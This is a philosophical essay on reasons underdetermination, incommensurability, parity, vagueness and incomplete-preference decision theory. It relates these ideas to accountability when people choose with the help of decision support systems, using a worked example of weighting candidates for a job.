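# When Reasons Do Not Settle a Choice: Reasons Underdetermination and Accountability in Automated Decisions

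## Reasons, values and choices left open

In 1986 the legal philosopher Joseph Raz described a person who must make an irrevocable choice between a career in law and a career as a clarinetist. Raz asks the reader to assume that neither career is better, and adds that nobody could seriously suppose the two to have exactly the same value. The person has considered everything that counts for and against each career, but these reasons establish neither that one is better nor that the two are equally good. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, calls this situation reasons underdetermination.

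Philosophers have mostly discussed such cases under the heading of incommensurability. Andersson and Herlitz (2022), in *Value Incommensurability*, trace the term's modern use in ethics to a 1958 lecture in which Isaiah Berlin suggested that different kinds of liberty might clash as absolute values without a common measure. Raz's work in the 1980s moved attention from abstract values to the options a person can choose. These cases are a problem for most moral theories, which assume that some available act is always at least as good as every other, or at least as well supported by reasons. Kozlovski has extended the problem to decision support systems, which are programs that recommend or rank options for a person who formally decides.

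### Reasons and their weights

A reason for action is a fact that counts in favour of doing something. For example, the fact that calling an ambulance might save someone's life is a reason to call one. Parfit (2001), who gives this example, concedes that the definition is nearly circular, since "counts in favour of" means much the same as "is a reason for". Reasons in this sense differ from motives. Parfit imagines jumping into a canal because of a false belief. The belief would explain the jump, but he would have no reason to jump. If the canal were frozen, he would have a reason not to, even if he had not noticed the ice. Whether the reasons settle a choice therefore depends on the facts that bear on the options, not on what moves the chooser.

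A lawyer's steady income is a genuine reason to go into law, even for someone who ought, all things considered, to become a musician. Working out what one ought to do requires some way of comparing reasons, usually called weighing. The philosopher John Broome takes this metaphor fairly literally, in an account that Raz describes and disputes in *Reasons*, a 2007 draft. On this account, each reason has a number that represents its weight, and one ought to do something if the numbers for it add up to more than the numbers against it. Broome then relaxes the account, so that weights may be inexact and the total need not be a simple sum. Raz doubts the relaxed version too. He finds the notion of a weight attached to a reason hard to make sense of, and describes deliberation as reasoning from propositions about the various reasons and how they bear on one another.

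This dispute matters for the two careers. If the reasons for law came to exactly 12 and the reasons for the clarinet to exactly 9, law would be better. If both came to 12, the careers would be equal. Given two exact numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so a person whose reasons added up this way could never be in the position Raz describes. Andersson and Herlitz make the point with length, weight and age. If two things have a length, either one is longer or they are equally long. If values behave differently, a single number for each option cannot represent them accurately.

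Anyone who accepts Raz's description has to give up exact totals, but can still weigh reasons in a looser sense. Even Broome allows that sometimes it is neither the case that one ought to do something nor the case that one ought not to. Raz points out that this can happen in two different situations. There may be no reasons either way, or, as with the would-be lawyer or clarinetist, there may be plenty of reasons on both sides that do not defeat one another.

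### Comparativism and the covering consideration

Kozlovski works within a theory of rational choice called comparativism, which Ruth Chang, a philosopher of law at Oxford, defends in *Comparativism* (2016). On this view, a choice is rational because of how strong the reasons for and against the options are relative to one another. An employer who hires Abigail cannot justify the choice by her experience alone, because the other applicants have merits too. The justification must be how the whole case for Abigail compares with the case for each of them.

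Every such comparison needs a respect in which to compare, which Chang calls the covering consideration. "Sushi is better than pizza" means nothing definite until the speaker has tastiness in mind, or nutrition, or price. Even "all things considered" stands for some definite set of criteria. The same two options can relate differently under different covering considerations. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007), one of two careers is clearly better for financial stability, but no comparison holds between them for the sense of purpose they would bring. A claim that the reasons leave a choice open is thus incomplete until someone says what the choice is supposed to serve. Not everyone accepts this part of the theory. Okapal contrasts Chang's approach, on which a single comprehensive value resolves each choice, with an orthodox approach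 whose defenders deny that such values are necessary.

Given the covering consideration, comparativism links each of the three standard results of a comparison to a response. One ought to choose A if it is better than B, and B if A is worse. If they are equally good, Kozlovski holds that one ought to pick either by a random process, while Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, claims only that flipping a coin is permissible. Elson, in *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?*, links value to reasons by holding that we ought to choose the best option, if there is one. In Raz's example there is no best option and no tie, so none of the three rules applies.

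Raz did not think that a choice needs a comparison in its favour. As Chang reads him, a choice needs only a reason for the option and no overall case against it. On that view, the person who takes up the clarinet has chosen rationally, and there is no puzzle about what grounds the choice. Comparativists have more to explain, because they need a comparative fact about the two careers, but neither career is better than the other and the two are not equally good.

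### Raz's basic belief

Raz thought that the choice between the two careers had an ordinary structure. His "basic belief" is that people usually face several options, any of which they could reasonably take or pass over. Reasons make an option eligible, meaning that they permit choosing it, but often do not require it. Someone with a free evening may have good reason to read, visit a friend or go to bed early, and she makes no mistake of reasoning whichever she does.

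According to Bridges (2023), in *Beyond ‘Rationalism’*, Raz wanted the basic belief to overturn the view he calls rationalist, on which people typically do what they think they have the strongest reason to do. A rationalist finds the basic belief alarming because, if I saw no stronger reason for A than for B, my reasons cannot explain why I did A rather than B, and my action starts to look like something that happened to me. Raz replies that reasons partly explain the action and that something else, such as what the person simply wants, explains the rest.

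Bridges accepts the basic belief but thinks that Raz has conceded too much. If a woman drove downtown and says she went to get a haircut, she has explained her trip. She may also be able to say why she did not take the train, but her explanation does not depend on that, and sometimes the question "why this rather than that?" has no answer. If Bridges is right, a person can act for a reason without being able to rank the alternatives.

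The basic belief does not by itself prove that reasons underdetermine choices in Kozlovski's sense. *Imperfect Reasons and Rational Options* (2012) accepts the belief but explains it differently. On its account, many reasons support an end that numerous acts would achieve, without favouring any one of those acts. For example, a reason to be at the office by nine does not favour one bus over another if both arrive in time. This implies nothing about conflicting values. It is also unsettled how often underdetermination in Kozlovski's sense occurs. Kozlovski calls it common and widespread, but lists establishing this, ideally with real cases, as a task for future research.

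### No common unit, no comparison, a tie, or missing facts

People easily confuse four conditions that can each make a choice look open: the lack of a common unit, incomparability, an exact tie and ignorance of the facts.

Strictly speaking, two things are incommensurable when they have no common unit of measurement. The Greeks got the idea from discovering that no ratio of whole numbers expresses how much longer a square's diagonal is than its side. Kozlovski gives the justice of immigration policies as a modern example. There is no unit of justice, no "Justone", in which to measure two policies, but a policy that rejects applicants because of their names is still less just than one that sets fair and unbiased quotas. The two policies have an ordinal ranking but no measurable (cardinal) distance between them.

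Chang concludes that the lack of a common unit cannot be what makes a choice hard, since a choice between incommensurable things can be very easy. For example, a lifetime achievement clearly adds more to a person's well-being than a slice of apple pie, even without a unit for measuring both. But she thinks widespread incommensurability would be a problem for methods such as cost-benefit analysis, which would then represent the value of the alternatives inaccurately at best.

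Incomparability is a stronger condition. Two options are incomparable, with respect to some covering consideration, if neither is better, they are not equal, and no other positive relation holds between them. Incomparable options cannot share a unit, because a shared scale would rank them, but the immigration policies show that options without a shared unit can still be comparable. Uncontested examples of incomparability are difficult to find. Chang offers Jean-Paul Sartre's young man, who must decide in wartime whether to join the Free French or stay with his mother, but only on Sartre's assumption that no reasons or values exist before the young man chooses. Without that assumption, the case looks like the choice between law and music, and Andersson and Herlitz include it among the examples whose explanation philosophers still dispute. Whether the number four is tastier than the colour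 blue is a different kind of question, because the covering consideration does not apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that theorists of practical reasoning give such questions little thought.

Two options that are exactly tied can still be compared. Two tickets for the same lottery at the same price, for example, are equally good buys, and taking a penny off one would make it the better buy. Raz's careers do not seem to work like that, since slightly improving the legal career would not make it better than the career as a clarinetist. This is the core of the small-improvement argument against treating such options as equal.

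When a choice seems unsettled, most people first assume that the chooser lacks information, and sometimes they are right. Chang describes a person on the way to work who wonders whether she turned off the kitchen lights, and so whether to go back. There is a fact about the lights, and she could learn it by looking in the kitchen. Chang also describes a diner who has tasted both the lemon sorbet and the apple pie and judges that neither tastes better to her, though they are not equally tasty either. Chang argues that the diner lacks no information, because her own judgment is the authority on what tastes better to her right now. Andersson and Herlitz similarly argue that, in weightier cases, consulting friends or experts will not help determine whether duties to one's country matter more than duties to one's parents.

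A sceptic can object that outside matters of taste we might always be missing something. Chang grants that people facing hard choices are probably ignorant of a good deal, but denies that they need knowledge before they can decide. She thinks the right standard is practical certainty, meaning enough confidence given what is at stake, and that people can be practically certain that two options are not equal and that neither is better. Her reply is convincing for a choice between desserts but less so for organ transplants or criminal sentences because, as she says herself, the standard becomes harder to meet as the stakes rise.

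### What the definition includes and leaves out

Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Raz uses "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably for options when neither is better and they are not equal in value. Andersson and Herlitz use "incommensurability" as an umbrella term for whatever turns out to explain such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends keeping the word for the lack of a cardinal scale, and Kozlovski does the same. Options that Raz calls incommensurate are instances of reasons underdetermination in Kozlovski's terms.

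Kozlovski's definition excludes exact ties, because in a tie the reasons establish that the options are equally good. Much of the surrounding discussion does not exclude them. Bridges says that an agent's view of her reasons "singularizes" upon an action when, on that view, she has stronger reason for that action than for any alternative. Reasons that fail to single out an option in this sense may be tied, and Bridges notes that the rationalist's worry arises just as much for equally good options. The difference is considerable for a chooser. "They were equally good, so I tossed a coin" is a true and complete account of a rational choice after a tie, but it would be false of the choice between the two careers.

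The definition does not specify why the reasons fail to settle the choice. It covers cases where the options are incomparable, where it is vague which is better, and where they stand in a fourth relation that Chang calls parity. Kozlovski evidently does not intend it to cover plain ignorance, although the word "establish", read literally, might seem to allow that. When he discusses a commanding officer who must decide how to respond to a mutiny, he says the decision is difficult because several courses of action are valid, and expressly not because the officer lacks diligence, information or computing power.

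This becomes pressing when someone must account for a decision to the people it affects. A doctor who follows a program's recommendation and gives an organ to patient A can cite facts in A's favour. But if other facts favour patient B and the reasons overall do not settle the choice, those facts do not explain why A came before B. Grant (2014) finds that judges are in a similar position, because when values are incommensurable, deciding either way is reasonable in a range of cases, yet in a sense arbitrary.

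## Why the options are not equal, and what explains it

Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to show that two options can fail to be equal even though neither is better. Andersson and Herlitz, who call it the most influential argument in the field, illustrate it with a choice between a week in Iceland and a week in Seoul. Call the week in Iceland A and the week in Seoul B, and let A+ be the same week in Iceland with a slightly better meal on the flight to Reykjavik. The argument then runs as follows:

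1. A is not better than B, and B is not better than A.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good.

Suppose the two weeks, A and B, were equally good. By transitivity, anything better than one of two equal things is also better than the other, an assumption Chang calls the substitutability of equality in *Hard Choices*. A+ is better than A, so it would also be better than B. Premise 3 contradicts this, so A and B cannot be equal. This step does not use premise 1, which separately rules out one week being better than the other. So none of the three standard relations (better, worse or equal) holds between A and B.

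Chang traces the argument to Ronald de Sousa, who published a version in 1974. Twenty years earlier, Leonard Savage had used related premises as a behavioural test for telling preference from indifference, without concluding that anything was incomparable. Chang adds the condition, neglected in some later versions, that A+ must be better in terms of the covering consideration. Her diner is choosing between pie and sorbet by taste, so whipped cream on the pie is relevant, but a dollar under the plate isn't, because it would change the question from what tastes better to what is better overall. The improvement must also be big enough to notice, so Chang allows a second dollop and some extra cinnamon if one dollop might fall within the diner's margin of error. She cites empirical work suggesting that people do make such judgments, which is some evidence that the pattern is common, but her opponents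 dispute whether the judgments are correct.

Raz and Chang both accept all three premises but disagree about what other relation, if any, holds between the two holidays. Other philosophers think one of two options is always better unless they are equal. They cannot accept all three premises, because premise 1 is false if one holiday is better, and premise 3 is false if the two are equal. Those who think we are ignorant of the correct ranking say one of these two premises is false but we cannot tell which. Those who think "better" is vague say premises 1 and 3 are not both definitely true. Premise 2 is hard to contest, since A+ is defined as a better version of A.

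The argument also depends on what "equally good" means. If it means only "roughly equally good", the inference fails, because A+ can be better than A while both remain roughly equal to B. The argument therefore rules out only exact equality.

### Incomparability

Raz gives the simplest explanation. On his view, if neither option is better and they are not equal, there is no further relation between them. The ordering of options by value is incomplete, meaning that some pairs have no ranking relative to each other.

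*The Hardness of the Practical Might* (Tenenbaum 2024) describes how such gaps could arise from the ordinary pursuit of several ends. Someone plans to have dinner and see a film, then discovers that the only acceptable films run from six to ten, the same hours that all the reasonable restaurants are open. She has to give up one. Her end of seeing a film gives her a ranking of films, with a better print of the same film above a worse one, and her end of dining out gives her a ranking of restaurants. But neither gives her a way to rank films against dinners, so learning that the cinema has a slightly better print leaves the choice as open as it was. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument, and it arises here without vagueness or missing information.

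Tenenbaum writes about instrumental rationality, the rational pursuit of whatever ends one has, and he grants that a person may also give one end priority over another. Raz's claim is about value itself. But the example makes it easier to imagine an incomplete ordering of values, in which values of the same kind can mostly be ranked against each other and values of different kinds rarely can.

Raz also argues that some relationships partly consist in a refusal to compare. On his view, someone who would consider exchanging time with a spouse for money misunderstands what it is to have a spouse. This seems right about marriage, but it is weaker evidence for incomparability than Raz supposes. A person can refuse to trade a friendship for money because she has compared the two and thinks the friendship is worth far more.

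Raz's two careers could be incomparable even if a large enough improvement would make one better than the other. The economist Mozaffar Qizilbash, in his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, suggests one definition on which two options are incomparable only if no change in the value of one would make it better or worse than the other. Raz's careers probably do not meet that definition, because a sufficiently splendid legal career would presumably be better than the life of a struggling clarinetist. But a defender of Raz need not accept it. An incomplete ordering can still rank one option above another that is worse in every relevant respect. Tenenbaum gives the example of choosing between two prime seats at a football match for $30, which let a parent take a child along, and one distant seat for $50. The two seats are better for saving money, for following the team and for spending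 time with the child. A legal career that improved so much that it left room for serious music might be better in the same way, and the two original careers could still be incomparable.

In *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, Chang (2012) objects that the explanation misdescribes what hard choices are like. If comparativism is correct and the options are incomparable, nothing can justify choosing either. Yet people who agonise over two careers do not feel that reasons have stopped applying. They go on weighing them, and they believe they can justify their eventual choice. An incomparabilist would have to say that this widespread impression is mistaken, which Chang finds implausible. The objection depends heavily on comparativism, which Raz rejects, so he can agree that the choice is justified while denying that a comparison justifies it.

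### Vagueness

In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, his chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's collection, Broome argues that when neither option is definitely better and they are not definitely equal, this is always because "better" is vague. He thinks these cases require neither a gap in the ordering nor a new relation.

A word is vague if it has borderline cases. Some men are definitely bald, some are definitely not, and for others there seems to be no definite answer. Broome analyses vagueness using supervaluation, the theory that a vague word has a range of permissible precise meanings, or sharpenings. A sentence is definitely true if it is true on all of them. The sharpenings of "better" differ in how they trade off the relevant considerations, so the week in Iceland is better than the week in Seoul on some sharpenings and worse on others.

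If every sharpening ranks the two options, then no sharpening makes all three premises of the small-improvement argument true. Premise 1 is true only on a sharpening that makes A and B equal, and on that sharpening A+ is better than B, so premise 3 is false. People may still find the argument persuasive because it is easy to move from "A is not definitely better than B", which is correct, to "A is definitely not better than B", which is incorrect on this view.

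To test the view, Broome returns to Sartre's student, keeping the option of staying with his mother fixed and varying that of leaving to fight. In the best versions, the journey is easy and the student is likely to contribute a great deal, so leaving is definitely better. In the worst, he will probably never arrive, so staying is definitely better. In the versions between these, neither is definitely better. Everyone in the debate can agree on this, but if Raz or Chang is right, some of the versions in between form a zone where it is plainly false that leaving is better, plainly false that staying is better, and plainly false that they are equal. Broome denies that such a zone exists.

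Broome's original argument used what he calls the collapsing principle. Applied to "better", it says that if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. One can flatly deny that X is better but not that Y is, and Broome found it natural to think that this asymmetry is enough to make Y better.

Suppose the zone exists, and consider a series of slightly safer versions of the journey, starting inside it. Eventually leaving becomes definitely better than staying. Because "better" is vague, this does not happen at a precise point, so there must first be borderline versions, where it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that leaving is better. In these versions it is still definitely false that staying is better, because that was already false when the journey was more dangerous. The collapsing principle then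 implies that leaving is definitely better in the borderline versions, which contradicts their being borderline. So if the principle holds, a zone where it is definitely false that either option is better cannot have a vague edge. Broome takes it as obvious that betterness is vague, so he concludes that there is no such zone, only a single range in which it is indefinite which option is better.

Luke Elson shows with an example that the collapsing principle leads to a contradiction. He prefers large countries for his holidays but does not otherwise care about their size. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is borderline. It is definitely false that Ireland is a better destination than France, but not definitely false that France is better than Ireland. The principle then implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, which requires France to be definitely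 large. Comparing France with China in the same way implies that France is definitely not large.

Broome now accepts this counterexample. He points out that Elson's preference is highly contrived, and that it does not produce the disputed kind of zone, since the only countries that are definitely neither better nor worse than France are equally good. Andersson and Herlitz, following Erik Carlson, defend a weaker principle, on which Y is definitely either better than X or equally good. Elson's case is not a counterexample to this principle, which still rules out the zone. But Broome sees no independent reason to believe it, and he seems right that one should not adopt it just to save the conclusion.

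Broome now relies more on the idea that betterness comes in degrees. As the journey becomes safer, the case for leaving grows stronger relative to the case for staying. Vagueness can account for this, because the safer the route, the more sharpenings there are on which leaving is better than staying. Without vagueness, all versions of leaving in the disputed zone have the same standing, since each is neither better than staying, nor worse, nor equal to it. Broome admits that this argument is inconclusive, because something else might explain the degrees. Chang doubts that real options can always be ordered so neatly. A small change to a career may introduce a consideration that was not relevant before, or may make the whole worse even though it looks like an improvement.

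The vagueness view's simplicity is probably the best reason to accept it. Nearly everyone agrees that "better" is vague, so Broome explains the open choices with something the other theories already include.

Chang's main objection, in her chapter of the same collection, is that people can resolve vagueness by decree but cannot resolve a hard choice that way. If it is indefinite whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can stipulate that he is, and no question remains. If we stipulate that investment banking is a better career than interior design, how the two compare is as open a question as before. Chang calls this remaining question a "resolutional remainder". Some defenders of the vagueness view attribute the remainder to anxiety about important decisions. Chang replies with the example of a teacher who must judge which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful. Little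 depends on the answer and the teacher may feel no anxiety, but decreeing that Timmy's painting is more beautiful than Tommy's does not settle whether it is.

The contrast is real, but it may have more to do with the kind of question at issue than with vagueness. If bald men were entitled to some benefit, a decree that Statham is bald would not seem to settle whether he ought to receive it. Cristian Constantinescu similarly suggests that stipulation fails in hard choices because the question is normative, meaning that it is about what is good or what one ought to do. Chang replies that anyone who says this must explain why normative vagueness is different, and that vagueness would then no longer be the explanation. It is fair to ask for that account, but her second point is less convincing, since vagueness would still explain why no particular ranking is definitely correct.

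It is also hard to believe that a change in how people use the word "better" could make one of two careers better than the other, yet it could if their lack of a definite ranking came from the word's meaning. Some philosophers therefore locate the vagueness in the world, comparing the case to a water droplet at the edge of a cloud that is neither definitely part of the cloud nor definitely outside it. Chang thinks her objection applies to this version too.

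### Parity and imprecise equality

Chang's own explanation starts by questioning the assumption that two options must be incomparable if neither is better and they are not equal. This follows only if better, worse and equal are the only ways two things can compare, a claim philosophers call the trichotomy thesis. The thesis holds for lengths and weights, but Chang sees no reason to expect it to hold for careers or works of art, which differ in kind as well as in amount. She proposes a fourth relation, parity. Two options are on a par when they differ in value by some amount but the difference favours neither, whereas equal options do not differ in value at all.

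The small-improvement argument cannot establish parity by itself, because it is equally consistent with incomparability. Chang therefore needs a separate argument, known as the chaining argument, to show that the options are comparable. Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was the better artist and that they were not equally good. Imagine an untalented sculptor. He is clearly a worse artist than Mozart, so the two are comparable. Then imagine a slightly better sculptor who differs from the first in just one respect, another who is slightly better in the same way, and so on until the series reaches Michelangelo. Chang's key premise is that a small difference in one respect cannot make two comparable things incomparable. If the first sculptor is comparable with Mozart, so is every other sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Since Michelangelo is neither better nor worse than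 Mozart and they are not equal, they must be comparable in some fourth way.

Critics have noticed that this looks like a sorites, the ancient puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to turn it into something that is not a heap, so after enough removals a single grain should still be a heap. That conclusion is false, and the usual diagnosis is that "heap" is vague. Elson argues that the chaining argument relies on vagueness in the same way. If "comparable with Mozart" is vague, the sculptors may stop being comparable with Mozart somewhere along the series, even though no single step seems able to make the difference.

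Chang replies that "comparable" could be vague only if one of the relations that make things comparable were vague, and that Elson's argument requires it to be vague on its own. This does not obviously help her, because a critic can agree and add that "worse than Mozart" is vague, as Broome would insist. The first sculptor is definitely worse than Mozart, Michelangelo is definitely not, and some sculptors in between are unclear cases. If the early sculptors are comparable to Mozart because they are worse than him, then comparability becomes unclear at the same point as "worse" does. The premise about small differences is then as suspect as the premise about grains of sand.

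Henrik Andersson raises a different objection. He suggests that any difference may be made up of small differences in single respects, so anyone who accepts Chang's premise has already ruled out incomparability between things connected by such a series. Chang denies that her argument begs the question. She says that her premise holds only for a limited class of cases, which includes Mozart and Michelangelo, but in the end she can only urge readers to think about such cases for themselves. The chaining argument therefore relies more on intuition than its form suggests. Chang may have better evidence in the resolutional remainder. If two careers are on a par, stipulating that one is better fails to settle how they compare because the stipulation is false.

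Parfit had proposed something close to parity much earlier. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he imagined a novelist and two poets competing for a literary prize. The second poet is better than the first, but neither poet is better or worse than the novelist. Parfit called the novelist and the poets roughly comparable, and insisted that the roughness is part of how the candidates are related and does not come from our ignorance. He later called this relation imprecise equality. Unlike exact equality, it is not transitive, since the novelist is imprecisely equal to each poet but the poets are not equal to each other.

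James Griffin had a similar idea, which he called rough equality and treated as a form of equality. Broome later explored the possibility that rough equality is a form of vagueness, while Qizilbash treats it as a definite relation of its own, which he calls "parity". On his interpretation, a slight improvement to one of two roughly equal options may not make it better than the other, but any significant improvement will.

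Chrisoula Andreou, whose chapter appears in Andersson and Herlitz's collection, thinks parity covers more than this. She describes someone who could spend the summer volunteering at a homeless shelter or finishing a philosophy book, where neither plan is better. Suppose the volunteer could also give a needy child a temporary home. That plan is considerably better than volunteering alone, but it may still not be better than finishing the book. If so, the original two plans were not even roughly equal in value. Andreou still thinks they may be on a par, because they belong to the same grade.

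Andreou explains this with a dissertation prize. The judges may be able to sort entries from very different disciplines into grades such as "good" and "excellent", and to rank two physics dissertations within a grade, but unable to rank either against a dissertation in creative writing. They also could not divide the grade more finely. If they put the better physics dissertation into a higher class and the worse one into a lower class, the creative writing dissertation would have no correct place, because it is neither better nor worse than either. Andreou's account explains parity without relying on Chang's idea of differences without direction. It also raises the question of how much the judges establish by saying that two entries are on a par, since one entry in a grade may be considerably better than another.

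### Ignorance

Forrester (2022), in *Epistemicism and Commensurability*, defends the view that for any two options, either one is better or they are equal, but in hard cases we cannot know which. This view, epistemicism, takes its name from a theory of vagueness. Epistemicists about baldness believe that an exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, although nobody could ever discover it. Epistemicists about value believe that there is likewise an exact salary at which a legal career becomes better than a career as a clarinetist, all else being equal.

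Forrester attributes this ignorance to general limits on our ability to tell options apart and reflect on them, rather than to a failure to check the facts. Philosophers call this kind of argument anti-luminosity, because its conclusion is that we are not always in a position to know a certain kind of fact. Suppose that a legal career improves by tiny steps until it is better than the alternative. Just past the point where law becomes better, a person might correctly believe that it is. But she could hardly tell this career from one a few steps back, where the belief would be false. Her belief is true partly by luck, so it is not knowledge. Near that point, then, one career can be better without anyone being in a position to know it.

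Epistemicism is simple, since it needs neither a fourth relation nor gaps in the ordering, and it keeps the familiar logic of "better". It also accounts for the small-improvement argument. On this view, we decline to say that A+ is better than B because we cannot tell whether it is, and we then mistake this uncertainty for a judgment that it is not.

Chang's diner is the obvious counterexample, because she seems to have the final say on what tastes better to her. Forrester answers that people can be ignorant of their own evaluations too. This is less strange than it sounds, since Chang herself allows the diner a margin of error. Chang would reply that an improvement bigger than the margin removes the difficulty. But adding two dollops of cream ensures only that the diner can tell the improved pie from the plain one. Her margin of error may be much wider in the disputed comparison, between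 pie and sorbet, because they are so different.

An exact crossover is harder to believe. Chang asks whether, for every pair of very different careers, there could really be a truth we are merely too stupid to discover about whether one more dollar of salary would make the first better. She can imagine such precision for baldness, but not for justice or the goodness of a career. An epistemicist can answer that rival views may face a similar problem. A zone in which the options are incomparable or on a par has two edges, one where the first option stops being worse and another where it starts being better. Either these edges are exact, which means two hidden boundaries instead of one, or they are vague, and the rival views need a theory of vagueness as well. This answer doesn't make the exact crossover more believable in itself, but it suggests that every side of the debate has to accept something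 odd.

If epistemicism is true, the reasons in these cases do settle how the options compare, but we don't know how they compare. Many apparent examples of reasons underdetermination would then be cases of incurable ignorance, which Kozlovski does not seem to have had in mind.

### Whether there was a best option to miss

The small-improvement argument gives good reason to think that options like Raz's careers are not exactly equal, and even its critics must explain why its premises seem true. None of these explanations of why the options appear not to be exactly equal is generally accepted, and which one is correct affects what one can say about a person who has chosen.

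If Raz, Chang or Parfit is right, neither option is best. If Forrester is right, one of them is, unless they are exactly tied. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, in *Consequences of comparability*, reach a similar result from a principle about the logic of comparative words such as "better". They argue that there is almost always a unique thing we ought to do, though they admit this may seem absurd. If the comparison is vague, then on every way of making "better" precise that ranks the options, one is better or they are equal. It is therefore definitely true that at least one is at least as good as the other, but this may not be definitely true of either option in particular.

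Suppose the doctor with one organ and two patients finds that urgency favours the first patient and likely years of life favour the second. She gives the organ to the first, and the second complains that he was the better candidate. On the views of Raz, Chang and Parfit, his complaint is false, and the doctor missed nothing. On Broome's view, it is neither definitely true nor definitely false. On Forrester's view, it may well be true, and the doctor may have made the wrong decision. It would still be harsh to blame her, because no amount of care would have revealed the mistake. But she could not have known on any of these views that the first patient was the better candidate, so she could not defend herself by claiming that she did.

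## Rational choice without a complete ranking

A doctor with one organ and two patients has to choose, even if she has no grounds for ranking one patient above the other or for calling them equal. Standard decision theory does not cover her case, because it assumes that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. This assumption, called completeness, is one of the axioms behind the expected utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, along with transitivity, continuity (which rules out sudden jumps in preference) and independence. Independence means that someone who prefers p to q also prefers a gamble that might yield p to an otherwise identical gamble that might yield q. According to the theorem, anyone who satisfies all the axioms chooses as if she had assigned each outcome a number, its utility, and preferred the gamble with the higher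 expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by probability.

The theorem does not hold without completeness. A traveller may have no preference between the week in Iceland and the week in Seoul, with or without the better meal on the flight. A utility function would have to rank the two weeks or give them equal value, and if their values were equal, she would prefer the week with the better meal. No single utility function can therefore represent her preferences.

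Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, was the first to develop a theory without the completeness assumption. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, quotes Aumann's remark that completeness, like other axioms, is inaccurate as a description of real life, but is also hard to accept as a standard of rationality. Aumann looked for a single function that respects whatever preferences a person has, so that if she prefers p to q, p gets the higher expected utility. But a higher expected utility doesn't always mean that she has a preference. The function also ranks Iceland above, below or level with Seoul, and one cannot tell from the numbers whether that ranking is accidental or reflects a real preference.

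Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, solve this problem by using a set of utility functions. They show that preferences over gambles satisfy independence and continuity exactly when there is a set U of utility functions such that:

p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U.

Here E_p(u) is the expected utility of p according to the function u. (The theorem also needs a technical condition on the set of prizes, which any finite set meets.) If some functions favour p and others favour q, the person neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Complete preferences are the special case in which one function is enough. A 2002 draft of the paper adds that maximising Aumann's single function leads to one option that nothing beats, whereas the whole set of functions identifies all such options.

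Incomplete preferences are easiest to picture as the decisions of a committee that acts only when it is unanimous. Each member has a complete ranking, and the committee prefers p to q if at least one member does and none prefers q to p. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) interprets incomplete preferences this way. The committee may be real, or it may stand for the different points of view that one person finds reasonable.

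### Permissible orderings

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz uses a similar structure to analyse value itself. He begins with all the preference orderings that are rationally permissible. One option is better than another if every permissible ordering ranks it higher, and two options are equally good if every permissible ordering ranks them equally. They are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one. Rabinowicz also allows permissible orderings to leave some pairs of options unranked, and two options are incomparable if every permissible ordering leaves them unranked.

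Rabinowicz's definitions make parity clear, but they do not specify what makes a preference permissible. Someone who thinks that reason always favours one of two careers will say that only one ordering is permissible, and her view is consistent with the definitions.

Alan Hájek and Rabinowicz extend the model to allow for degrees. If nearly all permissible orderings rank one option above another, the first comes close to being better. Broome argues that vagueness best explains why the case for leaving grows stronger as the journey of Sartre's student becomes safer. The extended model weakens this argument because it can also explain the change, with more of the permissible orderings favouring leaving as the journey becomes safer.

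### Four candidates and a range of weights

Suppose an employer scores four candidates out of ten for experience and for promise. Ana gets 8 for experience and 5 for promise, written (8, 5). Ben gets (5, 9), Cleo (7, 5.5) and Dev (6.6, 6.6). The employer thinks both criteria matter for this job, but the reasons do not fix exactly how much. They permit any weight w on experience from 0.4 to 0.7 (the admissible weights), with the remaining 1 − w on promise. Each admissible weight gives a different way of adding up the scores, so together they form a set of utility functions.

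Ana's total is 8w + 5(1 − w), or 5 + 3w. Ben's is 9 − 4w and Cleo's is 5.5 + 1.5w. Dev's total is 6.6 whatever the weight, because his two scores are the same.

| Weight on experience | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 6.20 | 7.40 | 6.10 | 6.60 |
| 0.5 | 6.50 | 7.00 | 6.25 | 6.60 |
| 0.571 | 6.71 | 6.71 | 6.36 | 6.60 |
| 0.6 | 6.80 | 6.60 | 6.40 | 6.60 |
| 0.7 | 7.10 | 6.20 | 6.55 | 6.60 |

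Ana and Ben tie when 5 + 3w = 9 − 4w, which gives w = 4/7, or about 0.571. Ben is ahead below that weight and Ana is ahead above it. Weights on both sides are admissible, so neither candidate is better. They are not equal either, since they tie at only one weight.

The example also shows the small-improvement pattern. If Ana's experience score rises from 8 to 8.5, her total becomes 5 + 3.5w and the crossing point moves to about 0.533. Her total is now higher at every weight, but Ben still beats her at the lower ones. Even a perfect 10 for experience would not put her ahead at every weight, because at w = 0.4 she would score 7.0 against his 7.4. She would need a higher score for promise. With 8 for experience and 7.5 for promise, for instance, she would score 7.7 against his 7.4 at w = 0.4, and her lead would grow as the weight rose.

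Ana's small improvement reduces the share of the admissible range on which Ben leads from about 57 per cent to about 44 per cent. In Hájek and Rabinowicz's terms, Ana has moved closer to being better than Ben. But these percentages depend on counting equal stretches of the range equally, and the reasons that set the range's limits may not justify that.

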